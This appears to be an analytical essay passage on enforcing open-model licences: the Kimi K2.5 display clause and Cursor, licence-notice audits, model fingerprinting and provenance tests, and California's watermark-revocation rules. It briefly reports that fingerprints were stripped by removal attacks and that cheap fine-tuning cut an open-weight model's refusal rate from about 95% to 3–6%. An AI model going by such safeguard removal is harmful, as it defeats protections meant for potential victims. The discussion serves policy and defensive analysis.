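Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph. The paragraph applies to any commercial product or service that uses the model, or anything derived from it, and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Such a product or service must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" on its user interface. Programmers call licences with such a requirement badgeware. Moonshot first used the wording for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Maffulli (2025) told an open-source mailing list at the time, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, that people were already arguing about what sort of clause it was.

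Cursor had far fewer than 100 million users, but Anysphere had announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. This was more than four times the revenue threshold. Read on its own, the licence paragraph therefore required Cursor to show "Kimi K2.5" on its screen, and naming the model in a technical report would not have been enough.

Cursor said it had complied through its inference partner, Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others on its own servers. This is plausible, because a copyright owner can offer the same work on different terms to different people, and may well excuse a paying customer from displaying its name. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor, said it was proud to see Kimi provide the foundation, and described the access through Fireworks as part of an "authorized commercial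 partnership". Without seeing the contract between Moonshot and Fireworks, outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot had waived the display requirement or just chose not to complain.

Four months later Moonshot put a similar exemption in writing, in its licence for Kimi K3. The licence keeps the display requirement but exempts companies that use the model internally, or that reach it through Moonshot's own products or "certified inference partners". As Willison noted, it also requires large businesses that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. This requirement applies to businesses that, together with their affiliates, take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Moonshot seems to have become more interested in payment than in having its name displayed.

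The K3 licence also fixes a drafting weakness in the Kimi K2 licence, which put the display paragraph at the end, after the disclaimer of warranties and well away from the conditions that the permission was "subject to". A court following *Jacobsen* could have treated that paragraph as a covenant. The K3 licence makes it a numbered condition and adds another requiring compliance with the law, so anyone who uses Kimi K3 for fraud breaks a condition of the licence. After the World of Warcraft ruling, though, that probably wouldn't turn the fraud into copyright infringement.

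### Why Cursor admitted it

There is no public sign that Moonshot threatened to end Cursor's rights. The paragraph added to Kimi K2.5's licence doesn't mention termination, and the K3 licence has no termination clause either. Moonshot could still have argued that Cursor had no permission to use the model in an unlabelled product, but it had good reasons not to. It was presumably earning something from the arrangement with Fireworks, and a famous American customer is good advertising. In the deterrence formula, p had reached 1, but e was still close to zero.

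Cursor admitted its link to Kimi K2.5 because a stranger had already made it public. The licence still put some pressure on Cursor's reputation, even though the licensor was on Cursor's side. Users quoted the display paragraph on Cursor's own forum and asked why the company had ignored it. Because of that paragraph, they could say that Cursor had broken a rule, rather than only that it had been less than candid.

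Cursor also had more to gain from not naming its base model than a blogger has from leaving out a photographer's name. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor's valuation depended on looking like an AI research company, and that its customers might object to a Chinese base model. Politicians did object, and in April the Republican chairs of two House committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The chairs asked for employees involved in those decisions to attend a briefing in person.

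### How often people pass the licence on

Cursor's case attracted attention because the company was famous. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) provide a better guide to ordinary behaviour in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. They checked whether people who pass on work under the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD meet the modest requirements to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice.

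Jewitt and colleagues began with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those that at least one person had "liked", along with the models they came from. They recorded which datasets each model's page named as training data, then searched GitHub for Python programs that loaded the model. This gave them 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model and an application. In 28,724 of the chains, all three items had a permissive label. They used software to check those chains for the full licence text and a notice naming a copyright holder.

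| Item with a permissive label | Number checked | Has the licence text | Has a copyright notice | Has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The applications probably do so much better because programmers on GitHub expect a LICENSE file in every project, whereas people on Hugging Face usually just put a label on the model card. Large organisations were no more careful. Of 462 items from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample, seven had both the text and the notice.

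The audit also followed the few models that did have both. Applications reproduced the model's copyright notice in 121 (5.75%) of their 2,104 links to such models.

Not all of this is a breach. A developer who uploads its own model without the licence text hasn't infringed anything, although anyone who redistributes the model can't pass on a text they never received. The 5.75% probably also makes applications look worse than they are. A program on GitHub often contains only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face when run. The MIT licence requires the notice in copies of the work, and a program that names a model without including it is arguably not a copy.

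The sample is unusual too, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), which follows licence labels instead of full licence texts, has the same limitation. A company that keeps quiet about its base model, as Cursor did at first, would not appear in either study.

Still, so few models come with a complete licence that leaving it out is clearly common. Like the websites that got photo credits wrong, most of these developers have probably never thought about it, so a harsher termination clause would not affect them.

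### Recognising a model from its behaviour

Most companies won't leave the name of their base model in their network traffic. A licensor who suspects that a product uses its model then has to identify the model from how the product behaves, which is much harder than using software to match copies of a photograph. McDuff and colleagues called for better ways of tracking whether users obey licences, and several methods now exist for recognising a model.

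Comparing tokenizers is one of the simplest tests. Many services charge by the token, the unit that the tokenizer produces, and report how many each request used. A tester can send a few hundred unusual strings, such as rare words or code with odd spacing, and see whose tokenizer gives the same counts. Companies that train a model further seldom change its tokenizer, because they would have to retrain the model to work with the new tokens. But developers sometimes use another laboratory's tokenizer for a model they train from scratch, so a match doesn't prove that one model came from the other. The comparison is also harder when a service hides its token counts.

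Before releasing the weights, a developer can also train the model to give a secret answer to a secret question that no ordinary user would ask. If a product later gives the same answer, it almost certainly contains the model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, in a small Llama model without making it perform worse, and the fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning. A developer needs many fingerprints because other users can block each one once the developer has revealed it as evidence. Fingerprints are less secure against someone trying to remove them. In a later paper, some of the same researchers defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful.

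Other tests need no preparation, including one that Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena proposed in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). The tester gives the suspect model and its supposed parent the same prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token. The tester then compares the suspect with a group of unrelated models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the others, it is probably a descendant. In trials on more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the descendants, and 90–95% of the models it identified as descendants were correctly identified. The largest model in the trials had 4 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion.

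Random prompts may miss the peculiarities of a particular model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) introduces LLMPrint, a test that uses prompts chosen to reveal them. A program searches for strange prompts that make the base model reliably choose one token over another, for example "cat" over "dog". The tester then checks whether the suspect model makes the same choices, either by running the prompts many times or by reading the token probabilities, if the service shows them. The tester first tries the prompts on models that don't come from the base, and uses the results to set how many matches are enough, which limits the rate of false accusations. In trials with five base models and about 700 suspects, LLMPrint did better than three earlier methods, and its fingerprints were robust to changes people had made to the models after release.

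A finished product is harder to test than a bare model. It usually adds hidden instructions, and *Stemma* (2026) warns that these, like further training, can change the specific responses that many tests rely on. Stemma instead compares the points at which models switch from one answer to another. Two models that different companies trained from scratch may both label one film review favourable and another hostile, but they will probably label some lukewarm reviews differently. A model and its descendant are more likely to switch from favourable to hostile at the same points. Stemma separated related from unrelated models more consistently than existing methods, across several model families and kinds of further training.

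Composer 2 would be a hard case for any of these tests. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power for its own training as Moonshot had used to train the base model. That is far more than an ordinary fine-tune uses, so more of the original model's behaviour has presumably changed.

Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false accusations if a developer used it on the whole market. Suppose Moonshot tests 1,000 coding products, of which 20 contain Kimi. The test detects 85% of the products that contain the model and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. Moonshot would find 17 of the 20 but also accuse about ten innocent companies, so more than a third of its accusations would be wrong. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer that finds a match should write to the company before ending its licence.

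If the company denies everything and the case goes to court, the licensor can ask the judge to let an expert inspect the weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports a significant gap between tests that examine a model's parameters and tests that use only its answers, which still struggle to establish where a model came from. A modest outside test might therefore be enough to start a case that could then be settled with a much better test of the weights. But this works only if a court can order the company to hand over its files.

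### Knowing the model without knowing the use

Once Moonshot knew that Composer 2 came from Kimi, it could check the display requirement by looking at Cursor's interface. It still did not know what Cursor's million users were doing with the model. If one of them was writing malware, neither Fynn's proxy nor a statistical test would have revealed it.

To enforce a ban on malware, a licensor has to recognise its model and also learn about the forbidden use. If it has an 80% chance of recognising its model in a product, and then a 5% chance of hearing about one customer's malware, p is 0.8 for a missing label but only 0.04 for the malware. Better fingerprinting could raise the 80% but not the 5%. Some products make the forbidden use easy to discover by advertising it, as the websites selling fake nudes did.

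When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders can't even identify it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives figures from the House committees' report, published in November. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 messages or calls a day from guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. A guest could try a provenance test on the assistant, but only Airbnb's staff can query the model that writes the summaries.

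The committees learned about these systems by requesting documents and briefings, which a licensor can't do without first going to court. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Airbnb and DoorDash, the delivery company, had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so no developer had a customer record to check. The committees didn't accuse either company of breaking the law, and using a model internally is usually legitimate, but the licensor can't see it happening.

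DoorDash's answers also give some idea of what a company would lose if a licensor did identify it and end its licence. DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It said that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to a different model almost immediately. For those uses, L is little more than the cost of switching.

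A licensor has nothing to test when someone runs a model on their own computer, because there is no public service to send prompts to and no bill that shows token counts. The licensor also cannot rely on the model's own safeguards to prevent misuse. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes how work estimated to cost $4,400 cut the refusal rate of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A criminal could do the same in private without Zhipu being able to find out.

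If a model's output reaches a victim, a watermark might help to identify the model. A developer can make a model slightly favour certain words, so that a detector can recognise a long enough passage. But the software that chooses each word usually adds the watermark, and a person running the weights can use different software. Some developers train the watermark into the weights instead, but further training the model or rewriting its output may weaken it. Even a clear watermark identifies only the model that produced a text, but the licensor needs to know who was using it.

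In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into the systems of several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek would have to know who the attacker was before it could end their licence.

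## California's duty to revoke licences

A developer that identifies someone who has broken its licence can normally choose whether to act, and most have chosen not to. But for about eight weeks in 2026, California law required the largest developers of image, video and audio models to revoke a licence within four days of learning that the licensee had disabled a model's hidden marks. In the deterrence formula, this requirement was meant to raise e, the chance that the licensor acts, to 1.

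### Hidden marks and a 96-hour deadline

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024 to help people tell AI-made pictures and recordings from real ones. Its main requirements took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), they applied to developers whose generative AI systems were open to the public in California and had more than a million monthly users. These developers had to put a latent disclosure, a hidden mark that software can read, in every image, video or audio recording their systems made. The mark had to give the developer's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They also had to offer users a visible label and provide a free tool for finding the hidden marks. The Act does not cover text, so an AI-written phishing email needs no mark.

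A licensee who runs the model on its own machines could switch the marking off. The *California AI Transparency Act* therefore required developers to bind their licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add marks. A developer that learned a licensee had removed this ability had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) amended the Act before it took effect. Under the amended Act, the state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel could ask a court to make the licensee stop. They could also sue a developer for $5,000 for each day it broke the Act. Private individuals can't sue under the Act.

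The licensee's duty to stop came from a statute, so the state would not have faced the doubts about copyright and damages that Henderson and Lemley raise over model licences. But that duty began only when the developer revoked the licence, and the developer had to revoke it only if it knew what the licensee had done. The Act also dealt only with marking, so a developer had no duty to revoke the licence of someone who made fake nudes but left the marks intact.

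### The dispute over irrevocable licences

In February 2026 Senator Josh Becker, who had written the original Act, introduced SB 1000 to revise it. The June draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), dropped the threshold of a million users, so a hobbyist who published a modified image model would have had the same duties as a large company. Every developer's licence would have had to require the licensee to keep the system compliant and allow the developer to end the licence if the licensee didn't. A developer that knew of a breach would have had 72 hours to terminate the licence.

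GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which develops image models, in asking for changes. GitHub argued that programmers can safely build on one another's work because open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and that a duty to revoke them would create uncertainty for everyone who reuses the work. A developer with an irrevocable licence like Stable Diffusion's would have had to break either the licence's terms or the law. The coalition also thought the duty was unnecessary, because the Act applied directly to developers who modified an AI system and deployed it. It preferred the approach of an EU code of practice, which only requires open-source developers to use their documentation to tell users about good practice.

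Bradley Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software non-profit, accused the coalition of misdirection in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. Kühn argued that the AI systems in wide use are proprietary services on company servers, and that GitHub had not named one open-source system whose release the law would prevent. A developer that chose the MIT licence could add its own terms, because MIT allows people who redistribute software to do so. The GPL already ends for anyone who breaks it, and it requires distributors who can't obey both the licence and another legal obligation to stop distributing the program.

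Kühn's first point fits ChatGPT better than it fits an image model that people download and run at home. If there is a conflict, the GPL requires developers to stop publishing the model, which would not help anyone who wanted to publish one. Removing a watermark does not breach the MIT licence or the GPL, because both let people modify the program. Someone replying to the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) on social media pointed out that a developer who terminated such a licence would itself be in breach. The same person objected that a licence with the terms in Becker's draft would no longer be open source, because it would restrict how people could change the program. Kühn was right that developers could write a licence to satisfy the draft, but they could not have kept using the standard licences unaltered.

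Others wanted to keep compulsory termination. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people record and preserve video evidence, wrote to Becker on 17 August that it found Kühn's analysis persuasive. It argued that a developer's compliance "protects no one" once a licensee has removed the marking, and that termination was the only way to stop that licensee. It also argued that people would learn to ignore the marks if some AI pictures carried them and equally realistic ones did not.

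GitHub had the better argument about licensees who offer a modified model to the public. Without the user threshold, the Act covers them directly, and a Senate analysis gave this as the reason for removing the threshold. WITNESS had a point about licensees who remove the marking at home and publish only the pictures. They offer no system to the public, so only the licensing rules could apply to them. They are also the licensees a developer is least likely to identify.

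Becker's case for the bill was mostly about the marks. He cited disinformation, harassment and fraud, and argued that marking costs little compared with developing a model, so small developers could afford it. He also acknowledged that some marking methods can't yet withstand a deliberate attack. He did not argue in his statement that the fear of losing a licence would change licensees' behaviour.

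### Terminate or send a notice

On 21 August, four days after WITNESS sent its letter, the Assembly replaced compulsory termination with what its analysts called a "notice-and-cure" provision. They said the change took account of common licensing practices. After that, no legislator voted against the bill, and it took effect as soon as the governor signed it on 30 September. CalMatters (2026) reproduces the enacted text and the earlier drafts, which differ as follows.

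| | Original Act | June draft of SB 1000 | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with over a million monthly users | All whose systems are publicly accessible in California | Same as the June draft |
| When licensing the system | Bind the licensee to keep the marking ability | Require compliance and reserve a right to terminate | Tell the licensee about its duties under the Act |
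| On learning of a breach | Revoke within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours | Terminate or send a notice within 72 hours |
| Which licensees | Any | Identifiable ones | Identifiable ones |
| Duty to monitor licensees | Not mentioned | None | None |
| When the licensee must comply or stop | After revocation, must stop | After termination, must stop | After a notice, must fix the system or stop |

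A licensee that receives a notice must either restore the marking or stop using the system and making it available, including any copies or modified versions. It has 96 hours to tell the developer which it has done. If it doesn't reply, or replies that it has done neither, the developer must report the licensee to the attorney general. The Act sets no deadline for that report.

Oddly, under the new text, a notice from the developer gives the licensee a legal duty to act and may come to the attorney general's attention, but terminating the licence does neither. The June draft expressly banned further use and redistribution after termination, whereas the enacted version attaches that ban to the notice. A terminated licensee who keeps running the model has therefore broken only the licence, and the developer would have to sue, with the same difficulties Meta would face over Llama. Termination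 may also achieve little when the weights are on a public page. Under a licence like MIT, which gives permission to anyone who obtains a copy, the licensee could arguably regain permission by downloading the files again.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new rules as a replacement for the revocation framework. This mostly answers GitHub's objection for open-source developers, who can send a notice and leave the licence in place. The user may then have to stop doing something the licence allows, but that duty comes from a statute, and open-source licences have never exempted anyone from the law. The coalition did not get everything it wanted, because developers must still report users who ignore the notice.

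### An image model with its marks removed

Suppose a small company publishes the weights of an image model, along with software that marks every picture the model generates. Someone calling themselves nightowl removes the marking and posts the modified model on a hosting site.

When the company published the model, it had to tell licensees about their duties. A paragraph on the download page would presumably be enough. The company doesn't have to look for modified copies. If a customer sends it a link to nightowl's version, it knows about a breach. But it has to respond only if the licensee is "identifiable", which the Act doesn't define. A username probably doesn't identify anyone, but a lawyer could argue that an account that accepts messages is identifiable enough to receive a notice, so a cautious company might send one.

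By offering the modified model to people in California, nightowl has probably become a developer under the Act, with their own duty to mark pictures. They could owe $5,000 a day, or $150,000 for a month, whether or not the company sends a notice. The state would have to find nightowl to collect the money. It could try to make the hosting site hand over the account details, which might lead to a real person or only to a disposable email address.

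Suppose that nightowl is a design studio in San Diego. The company has 72 hours from discovering what the studio did to terminate the licence or send a notice. If it sends a notice on the last day, the studio has another 96 hours, so a week can pass before the company has anything to report. A known business would probably restore the marking well before then.

If nobody identifies nightowl, the company has no further duty and the state has nobody to sue. Meanwhile, thousands of people may have downloaded the unmarked version. Those who only run it at home have not modified the model or offered it to the public, so the Act does not penalise them for making unmarked pictures.

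The company might not learn that a modified version exists. Finding an unmarked picture online proves little, because marks often disappear by accident. WITNESS explains that Content Credentials, the most widely used marking system, ties each mark to the exact contents of a file, so cropping the picture or saving it in another format breaks the mark. WITNESS found that this was one of the most common ways pictures on major platforms lost their marks. To show that someone had changed the model, the company would need to test the modified version.

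A developer also has some reason not to look for breaches of its licence. If it finds one, it has 72 hours to act and perhaps a duty to report a customer, but it faces no penalty for not knowing. Legislators could have required monitoring, but a developer can't monitor how people use weights they have downloaded, and the requirement might have persuaded small developers not to publish weights at all.

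### What the state can collect

The Act does most to deter businesses that operate openly. Suppose a company runs an unmarked image app for 60 days and could owe $300,000. If there is a 0.1 chance that the state notices, a 0.3 chance that it then sues and a 0.8 chance that it wins, the expected penalty is $7,200. If a developer has reported the company, the chance that the state notices rises to 1 and the expected penalty to $72,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a developer can contribute more by reporting what it knows than by ending a licence. The state's chance of winning is about twice Meta's chance of winning a contract claim in the Llama example, because the state has less to prove.

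Someone who modifies a model only for their own use faces weaker enforcement. The rule that counts each day as a new violation applies to developers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, but does not mention licensees. A private user who ignored a notice would apparently owe $5,000 per violation, plus the state's legal fees if it won. Two violations would bring $10,000 in penalties, half of what the anonymous operator in the earlier example expected to make. SB 1000 also deleted the provision that let officials seek an injunction against a licensee, though they may still be able to get one under the unfair competition law that San Francisco used against the deepfake websites.

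Courts will probably decide few cases under the original revocation rule. It was in force for 59 days, and SB 1000 ends any earlier lawsuit over conduct that the revised Act allows. A developer sued for warning a licensee instead of revoking its licence could probably have the case dismissed. A developer that knew an identifiable licensee was in breach and did nothing could not rely on SB 1000, because that is still a violation. The legislature seems to have expected few cases under the revised Act too, as the Assembly's appropriations committee predicted only "potential minor costs" for the state's justice department.

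### Model-hosting sites

From 1 January 2027 the Act will also apply to the site where nightowl posted the model, under a duty the California Legislature added in 2025. A site that offers source code or model weights for download must not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the required marks. The duty applies to sites of any size, so it covers a university's download page as well as Hugging Face. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces another law signed on 30 September, which revises what social media and other large platforms must do with marked content but leaves the duty on model-hosting sites unchanged.

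SB 1000 greatly broadened the hosting duty by removing the user threshold. Previously, a site could argue that only models with more than a million monthly users had to add marks. Now almost any image, video or audio model that Californians can download may have to add them. The Act has no exception for models published before it took effect, whose developers may have lost interest years ago.

A hosting site is much easier to reach than an anonymous user. Hugging Face is a known company with an address and lawyers, and it controls the download page. Anyone who finds nightowl's model can write to the site, which would then struggle to claim it didn't know about the model. Nobody has to identify nightowl, and the site can remove the model without going to court.

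The site also earns almost nothing from any single model, so b in the deterrence formula is tiny and a modest penalty should be enough to deter it. The daily rule doesn't mention hosting sites, but a site that knowingly kept 1,000 unmarked models could still owe $5 million if each model counted as one violation.

For the same reason, a site may remove models that are legal. If a model brings in no money and checking a complaint about it takes an engineer two hours, deleting the model is cheaper. The Act gives the uploader no procedure for objecting, unlike the copyright law that Meta used against copies of LLaMA. Sites might also refuse image models unless the uploader promises that the models add marks, but someone like nightowl could easily lie about this.

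Checking whether a model marks its pictures could be hard. A site could generate test pictures and run them through the developer's verification tool, which has to work automatically with other software. But separate software often adds the mark, as with text watermarks, so the weights alone may produce unmarked pictures. It is unclear whether a site that offers only the weights is then offering a system that fails to add marks.

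It is also unclear how much the Act requires of open-weight developers. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but people who have the weights and the code can often remove the marking step. SB 1000 requires a compliant mark only "to the extent it is technically feasible". A developer could argue that a mark nobody can disable isn't feasible for open weights, so an ordinary one is enough. If a court disagreed, hosting sites might have to remove most open-weight image models, including those whose developers had tried to comply.

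Removing nightowl's model would stop downloads only from that site. Someone who had saved a copy could post it on a site outside the United States, where California would have trouble collecting a $5,000 penalty.
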